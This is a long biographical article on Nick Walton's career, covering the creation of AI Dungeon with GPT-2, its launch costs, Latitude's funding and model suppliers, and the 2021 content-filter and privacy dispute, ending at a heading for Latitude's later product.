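# Nick Walton, creator of AI Dungeon and co-founder of Latitude: his career

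## Studies at Brigham Young University and the 2019 hackathon prototype

Nick Walton is a software engineer and the chief executive of Latitude, a company whose games use artificial intelligence to write their stories while people play. He is best known for AI Dungeon, which he built in 2019 as a computer science student at Brigham Young University (BYU) in Utah. A player reads a short passage and decides what to do, and a program then writes what happens next. Walton and his brother Alan founded Latitude to run the game, and in August 2026 the company opened a second product, the role-playing platform Voyage, to the public.

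### Robots, cars and a deep learning laboratory

Walton built robots in high school, he told the interview newsletter Warm Intro, and in his first year of college he joined a team that built a Mars rover and took it to a competition in southern Utah. He began his degree in mechanical engineering but switched to computer science after becoming interested in self-driving cars, partly because they might save lives. He told Grammens, who hosts a podcast on applied AI, that he liked the deep learning side of the problem, which involves training a program on examples instead of writing its rules by hand.

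The résumé Walton posted online as a student mostly describes work with sensors and machines. At BYU's Robotics and Dynamics Laboratory, he tested ways of estimating the joint angles of inflatable robots. As an intern at Autoliv Japan, part of a car safety equipment maker, he worked on a rig that tested cameras and radar on petabytes of raw sensor data. He also won approval there for a plan to replace human labelling with laser range-finding, and estimated the saving at over $1 million a year. His own projects included a 3D-printed robot arm and a simulated car that he trained to drive difficult roads.

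Walton told Grammens that his last internship before Latitude was in Pittsburgh at Aurora Innovation, a self-driving car company co-founded by Chris Urmson, the former head of Google's self-driving project. He probably did this internship in the summer of 2019, when the first AI Dungeon was already online. According to AI Business' *AI in tabletop games* (2021), Aurora offered to have him back after graduation, but he eventually declined.

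The most important group for the game was BYU's Perception, Control, and Cognition Laboratory, which works on deep learning under the professor David Wingate. Walton worked there in a team of four, developing Holodeck, an open-source simulator for training virtual robots and drones. Nothing in his résumé concerns language or storytelling, and the nearest thing to a game is Holodeck, which runs on the Unreal Engine, software that game studios use. Walton valued the company of the laboratory's other students, several of whom went on to Google Brain, Nvidia and self-driving car firms. He told Grammens he doubted the university would have helped him much without the group. In an interview with Harris (2020), *Creating the ever-improvising text adventures of AI Dungeon 2*, Walton said that Wingate also advised him on AI Dungeon as it developed. He finished his bachelor's degree in December 2019.

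### How a language model continues a sentence

AI Dungeon depends on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the unfinished sentence "You open the door and see a", the model calculates a probability for every word that might follow. It might give "man" a 4% probability, "dragon" 1%, and "of" almost zero (the figures are invented). The software draws a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sentence. Repeating this produces a paragraph. The units are often fragments of words, but the principle is the same.

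The model calculates the odds using numbers called parameters. During training, it predicts the next word of a real text, then adjusts its parameters slightly to make the actual next word more likely. After billions of these adjustments, the parameters contain a great deal of information about grammar and about which things tend to go together. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size.

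Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of texts. After training on some weeks' worth of fantasy stories, the model in the example would rate "dragon" as more likely relative to "man" than it did before. The Daily Beast's *Meet the Mormon College Student Behind Viral Artificial Intelligence Game AI Dungeon* gives another example, in which a model is trained further on Shakespeare to make it produce iambic pentameter.

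The last term is context, the text that the software gives the model to generate the next passage. If the context also contains the sentence "The house belongs to a vet", the odds of "dog" go up. If the software leaves that sentence out, the model cannot take it into account, even if the player read it a minute earlier.

A narrator needs to predict what could happen next in a story. Walton told Harris that a model that learns to predict the next word also learns, to a degree, to predict the next event, for example that somebody who gets stabbed might die.

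Walton used GPT-2, a model from the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI, which had trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI at first released only a small version, citing fears that the full-sized model would be misused, for example to mass-produce fake news. The small version was reported at the time to have 117 million parameters, a count OpenAI later corrected to 124 million.

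### A computer Dungeon Master

Walton came across GPT-2 at a BYU hackathon, according to TechBuzz News' *A Wizard, a Gamer, and a Robot Walk Into A Tavern*. He was trying out different deep learning software, saw that the smallest version of GPT-2 was available, and downloaded it. He had also just started playing Dungeons & Dragons with his family.

In Dungeons & Dragons, which dates from the 1970s, each player speaks for one character, and the Dungeon Master narrates the game and decides what follows from the players' actions. Walton had mostly played open-world video games such as Skyrim, where players can wander freely but can do only what the developers have provided for. Older text adventures such as Zork have the same limit: if a player types a command that the programmers didn't foresee, the game displays a message saying the command wasn't understood. A Dungeon Master can respond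 to actions nobody planned for. If a player wants to bribe a troll, for example, the Dungeon Master decides how the troll reacts. Walton told The Daily Beast, "You can do anything that you can describe with language."

That remark more or less explains why he had the idea when he did. The players and the Dungeon Master communicate in words, with the players describing their actions and the Dungeon Master responding, so a program that can continue any passage can at least attempt the Dungeon Master's role. Walton told Grammens that he and his brother had talked before about games with infinite worlds and had expected to wait five or ten years for them. He had a working prototype by the end of the hackathon.

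Besides narrating, a Dungeon Master sets the quests, referees the odds of survival and prepares material to keep the story coherent, according to TechBuzz News. GPT-2 came with no rules of play and no plan for the plot.

### One turn of the first version

The first version offered players a menu of actions instead of letting them do anything they could describe. According to Boing Boing's *AI Dungeon offers infinite, baffling adventures created with GPT-2*, Walton wrote the first couple of sentences and the action verbs, and the model wrote everything else.

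1. The game shows the handwritten opening. In the example that 50 Years of Text Games' *2019*, Aaron Reed's history of the game, reprints, the player enters a dungeon with sword and shield, hunting the necromancer who killed the player's family.
2. The model continues the story for a few sentences.
3. The model writes a short list of possible actions.
4. The player picks one by its number.
5. The software puts together a new context from three pieces, namely the opening, the latest block of story and the chosen action. From these the model writes the next block and the next list.

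Reed's transcript contains two menus of four options, and in both the options begin, in the same order, with "You attack", "You use", "You tell" and "You go". The software seems to have supplied these openings, with their handwritten verbs, and left the model to finish each sentence. The number of options may have changed, because Janelle Shane, who writes about the oddities of neural networks, counted three in AI Weirdness' *Dungeon crawling or lucid dreaming* (2019).

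In a post on the laboratory's blog, quoted by mxdwn Games, Walton said players were restricted to a menu because of "computational cost". A server can generate the outcome of a common menu choice once, store it, and show it to everyone who makes that choice, but it has to generate a new reply to every typed sentence. The Daily Beast calls the options "pre-generated", which is consistent with this explanation. Some of the text must still have been generated live, since 50 Years of Text Games describes words scrolling slowly up the screen, in green on black, to cover the wait for the server.

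Step 5 was bound to break the story's continuity. On the tenth turn, the model received only the opening, the ninth block and the player's latest choice, so it had no access to anything in between unless the ninth block mentioned it. The necromancer always stayed in the context because he was in the opening, but a companion the player met on turn three could drop out of the story by turn five. A conventional game would have kept a record of the companion, but this one kept only text and passed very little of it to the model.

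Yet the stories usually stopped making sense well before forgetting could matter. In Reed's transcript, the player meets a giant with a longsword and chooses to go through a passage full of ghouls. In the next block, the player joins the ghouls after a battle, and the narration turns to the dangers of dungeon crawls in general, addressing someone called Meg, who has not appeared before. One of the new options reads "You attack me with a slice of bread". This was only the second turn, so the context still held the whole story. The problem was that the model was too small to make good use of it. It could keep a phrase and sometimes a sentence coherent, but it could barely keep track of who was present or speaking. The line about dungeon crawls reads like a web forum post, the sort of text GPT-2 had learned from.

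The loop then made such slips worse. Once Meg was in the latest block, she was also in the context, and two of the four new options mention her. The necromancer was in the context as well but had not been mentioned again.

It is unclear whether Walton had fine-tuned this model. Shane called it a fine-tuned GPT-2 on AI Weirdness, but Walton told Grammens that he found text to fine-tune on only after OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 late in the year. The Daily Beast also presents fine-tuning as new in the second version. Walton's account is probably more reliable, though Shane was writing at the time and he was looking back. In a 2026 interview on The NFX Podcast, *How AI Is Rewriting Video Games w/ Nick Walton*, he recalled that the small model "could barely write a coherent sentence".

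### Dates and first players

The sources disagree on when the hackathon and the game's release took place. Less than a year later, Walton told Harris that he had the idea at a hackathon in March 2019 and released the game in May. He repeated the March date on The NFX Podcast, correcting a host who had suggested November. 50 Years of Text Games gives 15 April as the launch date and dates OpenAI's release of GPT-2 to April, just before the hackathon.

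The GPT-2 date is a mistake. TechBuzz News reports that OpenAI announced the model on 14 February, and the small version was public from then on, so a March hackathon is possible. Walton also told Warm Intro that he had been working on the project for eight months when it took off in early December. That puts the start at about the beginning of April, which roughly agrees with a March hackathon.

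The launch date is harder to settle. The Daily Beast also gives May, but its reporter had interviewed Walton, so it is hardly an independent source. The exact date of 15 April may well come from something Walton posted that day. He could have put the game online in April and drawn attention to it in May, but no source reports this, and the evidence only places the launch in spring 2019.

The audience was small. Walton told Harris the game had "a couple thousand" players, while The Daily Beast reported his estimate as several thousand in the first month. This was respectable for a student project that barely made sense, and according to 50 Years of Text Games, he considered improving or selling the game. But first he had to do the summer internship and finish his degree.

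By September, Nathan Whitmore, a neuroscience student at Northwestern University, had released GPT-2 Adventure, in which players typed whatever they liked instead of choosing from a menu. In AI Weirdness, Shane called it her latest obsession. The game let her put a giraffe in her backpack, but it moved her from a chasm into a building without warning and could not list what she was carrying. It ran in Google Colab, a service that lets people run code on Google's computers, so Whitmore did not have to pay for a server to answer every command. Typed actions were therefore possible even with a weak model, as long as somebody else supplied the hardware. The game still could not produce a coherent story. Walton got his chance to build one that could in November, when OpenAI released the full-sized GPT-2.

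## AI Dungeon 2: how it worked and how its launch led to a company

In November 2019, OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times as many as the model behind the first AI Dungeon. OpenAI said in its *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had found no strong evidence of misuse of the smaller models and saw little extra danger in the largest. When researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, the largest model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 of the 774-million-parameter model. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07.

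Walton went straight from the smallest model to the largest, so he saw a much bigger difference than that. According to 50 Years of Text Games, the improvement astonished him. In one story he started a band with a group of skeletons, and in another he brought a tree to life and became its best friend. These were odd but recognisably stories, and he began to wonder whether the game could be a commercial hit. The extra parameters may not fully explain the improvement, because Walton also fine-tuned the new model, which he had probably not done with the old one. Around the launch, he said he hadn't used the 774-million-parameter model enough to know whether it would have done as well.

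### Training on other people's stories

Walton wanted to stop GPT-2's text from drifting from a dungeon story into something like a forum post, so he looked for examples in which someone acts and the story describes what happens. He picked stories that address the reader as "you" from chooseyourstory.com, where members publish branching stories for readers to steer, and scraped about 30 megabytes of text. He said he could find no other site with a format consistent enough to scrape easily. The sample was less than a thousandth the size of the one OpenAI had used to train GPT-2.

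AIDungeon, the project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, explains how Walton prepared the training text. Each story was a tree that began with an opening and branched into choices, their results, and the further choices each result led to. Walton converted the trees into one long text file in which each choice appears as a typed command on a line starting with ">", followed by a passage giving the result. After training on this file, the model was likely to follow any line of that form with a passage describing the outcome, as the game required.

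Walton trained the model on eight Nvidia graphics processors with 32 gigabytes of memory each, which he could use through the BYU laboratory. They let the model learn from 32 samples of text at a time, which he found improved the quality. He trained it for about 1,000 steps but preferred the version from step 550, when it had been through the stories roughly twice.

The writers of those stories found out afterwards. 50 Years of Text Games reports that some were upset to discover the scraped text in a public GitHub account, and that they later noticed their characters' names appearing suspiciously often in AI Dungeon. One member of the site complained that Walton hadn't warned them, although the game was about to bring their small community a lot of attention. Posting the stories on GitHub without permission was fairly plainly copying, but whether training a model on them also counted was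 much less settled in 2019. Walton apologised and joined the site's chat server, and at least one member then considered the matter closed.

An outside developer raised a different objection on the Unity game engine's forum, in a thread called *AI getting into dungeon mastering, achieve kid level of dream logic*. The developer wrote that Walton was building a business on copyrighted work that various authors had contributed over almost two decades, and that this was worse than cloning a game with one's own code and graphics. Another user replied that AI Dungeon 2 was open source, so anyone could benefit from it. That doesn't really answer the objection, because Walton had the right to give away his own code but not the stories.

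### From a typed command to a reply

At the start of a game of AI Dungeon 2, the player chooses a setting and character, and the software uses them to build an opening. In an example from 50 Years of Text Games, the player is Ragnar, a wizard who has come to a ruin in search of a magical book. The human-written text ends at the word "but", and the model generates what follows, in which the book turns out to have burned.

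A few turns later, the player types "see if I can fly". The software first rewrites this as "You see if you can fly", because the model has learned from second-person stories. Players could type anything, though PC Gamer's *This AI writes a text adventure while you play it* advised starting with a verb.

The software then assembles the context, which always includes a sentence describing the character and setting, followed by the most recent turns, each an action and its result, and then the new command. *50 Years of Text Games* gives the number of past turns as eight, while *Here Be Dragons*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says ten. Both numbers probably come from Walton, who gave eight in his description of the game at launch and wrote "8-10" elsewhere. Either was a big improvement on the first version, which kept only the latest block of story. With eight turns,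 a companion the player met on turn three would stay in the context until turn eleven, and longer if the story mentioned them again.

The next difficulty was repetition. A phrase that has just appeared twice is fairly likely to appear a third time, and every repeat goes back into the context and raises the odds further. Walton told Harris that GPT-2 was especially prone to this when the software favoured the most likely words. According to *Here Be Dragons*, he addressed this with a penalty that lowered the odds of drawing words the model had already used, an idea he took from CTRL, a language model made by Salesforce.

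The penalty helped but did not solve the problem. In a comment on Walton's *AI Dungeon 2 is Released!* (2019), the blog post that announced the game, one player reported typing "debug this program" and repeatedly getting the sentence "You find that the program works perfectly". In bad cases, the game only prompted the player to try a different action.

Finally, because the model often stops in the middle of a sentence, the software cuts the unfinished part from the reply. It also removes any markers that separated one story from the next in the training file. The reply to Ragnar's attempt at flying was a short passage in which he fails miserably, falls, tries again and succeeds.

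The game also recognised a few endings. Players' transcripts show it declaring victory after "You live happily ever after", and one player won by typing "live happily ever after". Otherwise there were still no rules, and the model tended to accept whatever the player typed. *Here Be Dragons* describes *The Squire*, a short film that two amateur filmmakers made from an AI Dungeon 2 session, in which bandits hand the hero their sword because he asks for it. A December 2019 thread on the forum Tildes, *AI Dungeon 2*, passed on a tip that players who wanted more resistance could begin a command with "attempt to". This made failure a plausible continuation, and one player who attempted to steal a horse got kicked in the groin.

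### Who paid for the launch

Letting players type freely brought back the computing cost that the first version's menus had kept down. When Walton released AI Dungeon 2 on 5 December 2019, he avoided this cost by using Google Colab, as Nathan Whitmore had done with GPT-2 Adventure. He later recalled on NFX's podcast that as a student he had no money for graphics processors and had thought, "let Google pay".

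Google did pay for the processors, but not for the download. A Colab session runs on a temporary machine, and the game had to copy the model to it each time someone played. The file was about 5 gigabytes, and Google charged the host 30 to 40 cents for each transfer. (50 Years of Text Games calls the file training data, but the stories came to only 30 megabytes. The 5 gigabytes were the model.)

The BYU laboratory, which sponsored the release, covered the charges. In Walton's account, quoted in 50 Years of Text Games, the laboratory was fine with $2,000 a day and with $7,000, but got nervous at $15,000. At $20,000 everyone agreed they had to do something, and at $30,000 the laboratory prepared to shut the game down. The total reached $50,000 in three days.

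Walton gave Harris a lower figure in January 2020, saying that the charges had passed $20,000 "within a few days" and that they had then taken the game offline. Both figures come from Walton. The $20,000 was probably the total when he and the laboratory decided to act, and the $50,000 was probably what they owed once all the charges were in. He may also have been giving a cautious figure while the matter was fresh, since $50,000 is also "over $20,000". Neither account mentions a refund from Google or a repayment to the laboratory.

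Dividing the total download cost by the price per download gives a rough count of how often people started the game. At 30 to 40 cents each, $20,000 pays for about 50,000 to 67,000 downloads, and $50,000 pays for about 125,000 to 167,000.

The audience is usually given as 100,000 players in the first week, as in 50 Years of Text Games and Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020). The larger bill fits this figure if people played more than once, since the charges were per session, not per person. Even if all 100,000 played during the three expensive days, the bill would imply only 1.25 to 1.67 sessions each. That is plausible because the game often crashed, and Walton advised players whose game froze to restart Colab. The smaller bill is also possible if many of the week's players arrived after the charges had stopped, so we can't tell from the audience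 figure which total is right.

Walton later recalled on NFX's podcast that 100,000 people were playing within about a day, but the download costs cast doubt on this. Downloads for that many players would have cost $30,000 to $40,000 that day. The Tildes thread, written as the game went offline, cites a tweet in which he put the cost at $10,000 a day, which corresponds to 25,000 to 33,000 downloads. A week is a safer estimate of the time the game took to reach 100,000 players.

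Within hours of the shutdown, volunteers among the players solved the bandwidth problem by setting up a torrent, which shares a file by having everyone who downloads it also pass pieces of it to others. The notebook could now fetch the model from other people's computers instead of the laboratory's paid storage, which ended the charges. Starting a game took longer, but it was free again.

### From a notebook to Latitude

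The torrent had removed the $50,000 cost within days, and Colab was still supplying the processors for free, so the bill did not in itself make a company necessary. But playing in a Colab notebook was awkward, because players had to run blocks of code in a web page, it worked badly on phones, and sessions froze. Most people could not run the game at home either. The project's GitHub page recommended a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory and warned that without one each turn could take a couple of minutes or more. Alan Walton told TechBuzz News that fewer than 1% of desktop users had a good enough card.

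Reaching everyone else meant running the model on rented servers and paying for every reply. When a reader suggested this under the launch post, Walton answered that he would love to but needed a way to cover the cost. A month later, he told Harris that they had turned the game into a startup because only a business could sustain a good version of it.

Walton expected AI Dungeon 2 to be a fun side project before he took a job. Instead, he turned down Aurora's offer and brought in his brother Alan as co-founder. TechBuzz News reports that he realised the game's potential when downloads reached a million after about a month, but he had already committed himself by then. The company was under way when he spoke to Harris in an interview published on 9 January 2020.

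The first team was small. Braydon Batungbacal, an app developer, built the mobile apps in a week. Alan worked on the servers needed to run the model for many people, and Thorsten Kreutz helped plan the idea's long-term direction.

Wikipedia calls Nick the chief technology officer at the time of the relaunch. TechBuzz News, which interviewed both brothers in November 2020, calls Nick chief executive and Alan chief technology officer. Lee's article for Nvidia, *‘AI Dungeon’ Creator Nick Walton Uses AI to Generate Infinite Gaming Storylines*, also calls Nick chief executive. Wikipedia has probably given Nick his brother's title, since Alan was in charge of the infrastructure from the start, though Nick may have used it briefly, as titles can be loose in a company a few weeks old.

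The first regular income came from Patreon, a site where supporters pledge a monthly sum. Walton opened a page there to fund an app, and before the end of December, when the game had been out for less than a month, it was bringing in over $15,000 a month, according to GamingOnLinux's *You can now play the machine generated AI Dungeon 2 in your browser easily* (2019). That monthly income was less than the launch had cost in an average day, and Walton now also had to pay for new servers, an expense he had avoided by using Colab.

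By the time of that article, players could use an ordinary website instead of the notebook. The apps came out the same month, and early users reported errors, apparently because the servers were overloaded. On 17 December, Walton announced in a tweet reproduced by mxdwn Games that the game would be completely free until the end of the year. The plan after that was to keep a basic version free and charge for a premium one with extra modes to pay for the servers.

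The move to servers changed who controlled the game. At launch, anyone could take the code and the model and run a private copy, and the code's licence allowed people to modify and sell it. Players of the hosted version did not need the hardware to run the model, but they depended on Latitude to keep the game running and to decide how it worked. The public code was last updated on 25 July 2020 and has since been closed to changes, according to the open-source index Ecosyste.ms, which records 550 copies made by other developers. The 2019 model is still available. lukasstraub2's *AI Dungeon 2 model*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, provides the version from the original torrent, and several hundred people a month download it.

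## Latitude from 2020 to 2024: funding, staff and the moderation dispute

Once AI Dungeon ran on rented servers, every reply cost Latitude money, and most players paid nothing. Walton told TechBuzz News that hundreds of thousands of users were soon costing the company thousands of dollars a day. The $15,000 a month from Patreon came to about $500 a day, so Latitude needed investors almost immediately.

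### Two rounds of investment

Latitude's first known funding was $750,000. According to Publishers Weekly, the company raised it before the pandemic and hired its first employees. But TechBuzz News wrote in February 2021 that Latitude's first institutional round, led by the Utah investment firm Album VC, had taken place only six months earlier, which would be about August 2020.

These are probably the same investment, though they could be two, since Publishers Weekly names no investor and TechBuzz News gives no amount. Walton said he met Album while server costs were shooting up, in the winter after the launch, and a deal from that winter could easily have closed or become public in the summer.

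The second round, announced in early February 2021, raised $3.3 million in seed funding. NFX of San Francisco led it, and Album VC and Griffin Gaming Partners of Los Angeles took part. This brought the known total to just over $4 million. Game World Observer quoted NFX's James Currier as calling Latitude "already by far the leading AI games company", though Latitude had hardly any competitors.

Latitude planned to use the money to expand its platform and hire engineers and AI specialists, according to FinSMEs (2021), a site that reports on company funding. The platform was supposed to let the owners of existing stories turn them into games within months. Walton had already told Publishers Weekly that he hoped book publishers would license the technology for games set in the worlds of their novels. But at the time of the seed round, AI Dungeon was still Latitude's only product.

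### Staff and players

Latitude had twelve full-time developers in November 2020, according to TechBuzz News. At the end of April 2021, Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* gave a total of 20 employees. The first figure counts only developers and the second counts everyone, so the difference is not clear evidence of growth paid for by the seed round. Latitude may have hired several people or hardly any between the two dates.

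An undated newsletter interview with Walton also gives a headcount of 12. It lists Latitude as a seed-stage company, which suggests 2021 or later. Walton says in it that a company can't convince users it cares about them just by saying so in a blog post or community update. He sounds as if he had already been through the 2021 moderation dispute, in which case the staff may have shrunk from 20 to 12, though the evidence for this is thin.

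AI Dungeon's reported user numbers rose and then fell. Publishers Weekly reported over 1 million monthly active users in August 2020, TechBuzz News reported over 2 million in November, and FinSMEs reported about 1.5 million in February 2021. Either the audience fell by about a quarter over the winter or the November figure was too high.

Monthly users are also a different measure from the million downloads in the game's first month or so, since one person could download it several times. Lee gives another measure, an average of 150,000 new players a month. None of these figures is a count of paying players.

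### Dragon and the dependence on OpenAI

Players became willing to pay because of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in June 2020. It has 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as the GPT-2 model behind AI Dungeon 2. Latitude got early access and spent several weeks fine-tuning it on AI Dungeon data and comparing players' reactions to the old and new models. Walton told Publishers Weekly that players could tell very clearly when Latitude had switched them to GPT-3, and that many offered to pay to use it.

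In July 2020, Latitude offered the new model to subscribers as Dragon, for $10 a month. Free players got Griffin, which used a smaller version of GPT-3. In the announcement, *AI Dungeon: Dragon Model Upgrade*, Walton shared a story that he said stayed coherent for hundreds of actions. He admitted it might be "slightly cherry picked" but wrote that this level of coherence was normal for the model.

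Janelle Shane, who had written about the first version, made a somewhat fairer comparison by playing AI Dungeon 2 as a goose both around its launch and in July 2020. She told Publishers Weekly that the game had become much better at remembering that she had wings and a beak and got around by flying.

Anyone could download GPT-2, but OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers, so AI Dungeon had to send the context to OpenAI on every turn and wait for the continuation. Players could not have run GPT-3 at home anyway. Alan Walton told TechBuzz News that serving even one person took a cluster of data-centre machines.

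Latitude could look for cheaper servers for the models it ran itself, but with GPT-3 it had to accept OpenAI's terms. It switched servers at least once, probably in 2020, moving to the cloud company CoreWeave after what Walton called a few months of struggling with demand. According to CoreWeave's promotional page *AI Dungeon*, the move cut computing costs by 76%, and Walton credited the savings with keeping the free version going.

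OpenAI therefore had a good deal of control over the game. AI Dungeon once began misreading what players typed, and Walton told them the cause seemed to be a change OpenAI had made to its engine. OpenAI could also monitor the text that passed through its servers, set rules for it and cut off Latitude, which had no other supplier of language models.

### The filter of April 2021

Until 2021, Walton was permissive about sexual content. AI Dungeon started in a safe mode, which players could switch off. A Utah Business reporter switched it off for the article *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*, and a story about a princess rescuing her kingdom soon turned graphic. Walton said in February 2021 that Latitude was more interested in helping players avoid content they didn't want to see than in clamping down. He said restrictions were difficult because an AI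 game starts with everything possible and programmers have to work out how to constrain it, whereas in a conventional game they have to put everything in themselves.

Accounts differ on how Latitude came to address sexual content involving children. Latitude's 2023 statement, *OpenAI and Filters*, says the company learned in early 2021 that players were publishing such stories and itself opened discussions with OpenAI. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, which draws on reporting by Wired, says that a new monitoring system revealed that some players were typing words that led the game to generate such stories, and that OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately.

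Both accounts could be true if Latitude told OpenAI about the published stories and OpenAI then found more. But Latitude wrote its account after changing suppliers, and it had an obvious reason to present itself as the one that came forward.

The pressure to act quickly came from OpenAI. Latitude said it could either adopt OpenAI's filters, which also blocked sex in general and fantasy violence, or build its own in a very short time. It built its own, believing that OpenAI might otherwise shut the game down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that moderation decisions were sometimes difficult, "but not this one".

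Latitude switched the filter on as a test on 26 April without telling players. When a story triggered it, the game displayed a message that the AI didn't know what to say. According to Utah Business, mentioning an "eight-year-old laptop" was enough to trigger the filter. Techdirt describes it as a blocklist, and software that searches for words can match an age without identifying who or what the age refers to.

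One player told Vice that the filter had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, right after a swear word. In another story, the same player played a mother, and the filter stopped the AI from mentioning her children, even when she hugged them goodbye before work. Screenshots that players posted suggest that the filter also missed some passages it should have caught.

### Private stories and the players' revolt

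The filter also led Latitude's staff to read stories that players had never published. In a blog post on 27 April, the company said it reviewed flagged content to improve the filter, enforce its policies and comply with the law. It then explained on the chat service Discord that a moderator would stop reading if a flag looked mistaken, but might also look through the player's other stories if it looked correct.

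That same week, a security researcher using the name AetherDevSecOps published a report on flaws in the game, one of which had exposed everything players typed. The researcher estimated that about a third of the stories were sexually explicit and about half contained some kind of adult material, and warned that anyone else who obtained the data could use it for blackmail.

Walton told Vice that people looked at stories only in the "very few cases" that violated the terms of service. A Latitude developer would then check that the automated system was accurate and remove anything that broke the rules. He called the flags on innocent stories errors and promised to fix them. He also said every technology company faced a tension between users' freedom and the community's safety. Latitude's statement, quoted by Screen Rant (2021), affirmed both "freedom of thought and expression" and "zero tolerance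 for sexual content involving minors". Walton's remarks in Vice don't mention OpenAI, whose deadline would have explained why the filter was so crude.

Most of the critics accepted that Latitude had to keep sexual content involving children out of the game. Some feared the filter was only a beginning. One wrote on Discord that almost everyone might accept the current ban, but that it was hard to invest in a product whose rules could expand arbitrarily. Others objected mainly to their stories being read. A player who used AI Dungeon to deal with having been sexually abused as a child compared the change to discovering "a hidden camera in the bedroom".

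Walton's assurance that reviews were rare doesn't really answer that objection, because players can't predict which of their stories a stranger will read when the filter flags even a mention of a laptop's age. But Latitude could hardly measure the filter's mistakes without reading some of the stories it flagged. It could have asked players to submit false positives voluntarily, and it later adopted a similar rule.

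The game's rating on Google's app store, once as high as 4.8 out of 5, fell to 2.6, partly because angry players set out to lower it. The moderators of an unofficial Discord server effectively closed it so that they could sleep. Utah Business reported that the server of a new competitor, NovelAI, grew from no members to over 6,000 in a few days, before NovelAI had released even a test version. NovelAI used GPT-Neo, an open-source model that OpenAI did not control.

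Utah Business also wrote that Latitude had done nothing to address the complaints in the three weeks since the filter appeared. This is a little harsh, since Walton had answered Vice's questions within days, but it shows how little of his answers reached the players.

The game itself had produced some of the prohibited content. Players discovered "unsafe data" in the texts on which Latitude had fine-tuned its model. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, then found that OpenAI's underlying model had the same problem. The game could therefore generate such passages unprompted, and a filter that checked the whole context could easily attribute them to the player. The first version of the filter also banned accounts automatically, and Latitude later admitted that some players had lost their accounts over content they didn't write.

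### New rules and new suppliers

In August 2021, Latitude ended the manual review of private stories. It also reached an agreement with OpenAI under which a command that set off OpenAI's filter would go to one of Latitude's own models instead of stopping the game. Techdirt notes that affected players got slower replies but fewer interruptions.

According to *The creators of AI Dungeon are launching an experimental AI-powered game platform* (2021), Walton expected Latitude to eventually host most of its models itself, including some based on open-source projects. Latitude at least partly did so, moving Griffin to a fine-tuned version of GPT-J, an open-source model. Dragon, however, moved to Jurassic-1 Jumbo, a 178-billion-parameter model from another company, AI21 Labs. In PC Gamer's *This is the most demanding PC game in terms of GPU power*, Walton gave a machine with four $10,000 graphics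 processors as an example of the hardware involved.

AI21 Labs' *How Latitude scaled production of their gaming worlds while reducing costs* (2022) gives the new supplier's account of the switch. It says that OpenAI's policy against violence ruled out swords and fights, and that role-playing without weapons was impossible. This account is probably exaggerated, because AI Dungeon had run on GPT-3 as an adventure game for more than a year, but it is consistent with Latitude's complaint that OpenAI's filters were too strict for fantasy violence.

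Cost was the other reason. Latitude called AI one of its most significant ongoing expenses, and after some experiments it replaced Jumbo with Jurassic-1 Grande, which has 17 billion parameters. To make up for the smaller model, it used a method called Hydra, which generates several replies and selects the best. Computing costs rise roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so about ten replies from Grande should cost as much as one from Jumbo. AI21 Labs, which was selling the product, claims that the quality came close to that of larger models but gives no measurements.

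Generating several replies also made moderation less intrusive. In 2022, Latitude introduced what it calls the Walls Approach, which restricts what the AI may write and leaves private stories unmoderated. According to Latitude's *AI Dungeon Guidebook*, the software generates several replies and, if one fails the filter, can give the player another. If none passes, the player sees a message explaining what happened. Published stories must still follow the community guidelines.

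Latitude also encrypts stories, though it has to decrypt the parts it sends to the model. This should help against a leak like the one in 2021, but players still have to trust Latitude and its suppliers. Latitude's *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?* says that staff now read players' text only with the player's permission, for example when someone asks for support or submits feedback with the text attached.

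In its 2023 statement, Latitude apologised to the players it had hurt. It said it no longer depended on a single AI supplier and had parted ways with employees and consultants whose advice it regretted following. It blamed OpenAI for some of what had happened but accepted responsibility for choosing its partners.

### Advertising and the Steam version

Latitude still had to pay for the people who played for free. At first it limited their play with "energy", which ran down as they played and took time to refill. In June 2022 it replaced energy with advertisements, which interrupted play but allowed unlimited turns. After complaints, Latitude tested a version in which players watched advertisements to build up a stock of turns.

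Latitude dropped advertising in December 2022, in its Unchained update. *Wreak havoc with this completely free D&D inspired AI story generator* (2022) welcomed the change, as the advertisements had put its writer off. Savings from smaller models probably helped make the change possible, since AI21 Labs published its account of those savings the same month.

The advertisements had also complicated the game's release on Steam, Valve's online store. Valve doesn't allow free games supported by advertising, so Latitude charged a one-time fee of $30 there. According to TechRaptor's *AI Dungeon Steam Release Prompts Community Backlash*, players complained that the fee bought them only the Griffin model, which they could use for free on their phones. Dragon still required a subscription through Latitude's website or the mobile apps. Latitude no longer had its original reason for the fee once it gave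 up advertising. It withdrew the Steam version on 12 March 2024 but kept the game available in web browsers and on phones.

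## From Heroes to Voyage: Walton's second product

By 2023, AI Dungeon had better models and clearer rules on privacy, but it still forgot earlier events. A player could spare a bandit's life and meet him fifty turns later as a stranger, because their first meeting had dropped out of the context. Latitude's *What is the Memory System?* admits that choices the AI forgets "actually become meaningless", even though Latitude had promised players that their choices would count.

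The model also mixed up details that were still in its context. According to Latitude's *Why does the AI forget or mix things up?*, once a name such as Bob appeared there, the model became more likely to give it to other characters.

Walton had known for years that AI Dungeon fell short. In a post promoting its Dragon model, Latitude described worlds that change with the player's actions and characters who feel alive, but admitted that AI Dungeon had not yet achieved this. On The NFX Podcast, Walton said the early game's wild inventions were part of its charm. He wanted his next game to be one where players gain strength, keep possessions and make lasting enemies, and such inventions are less charming in that kind of game.

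### Heroes, a role-playing mode

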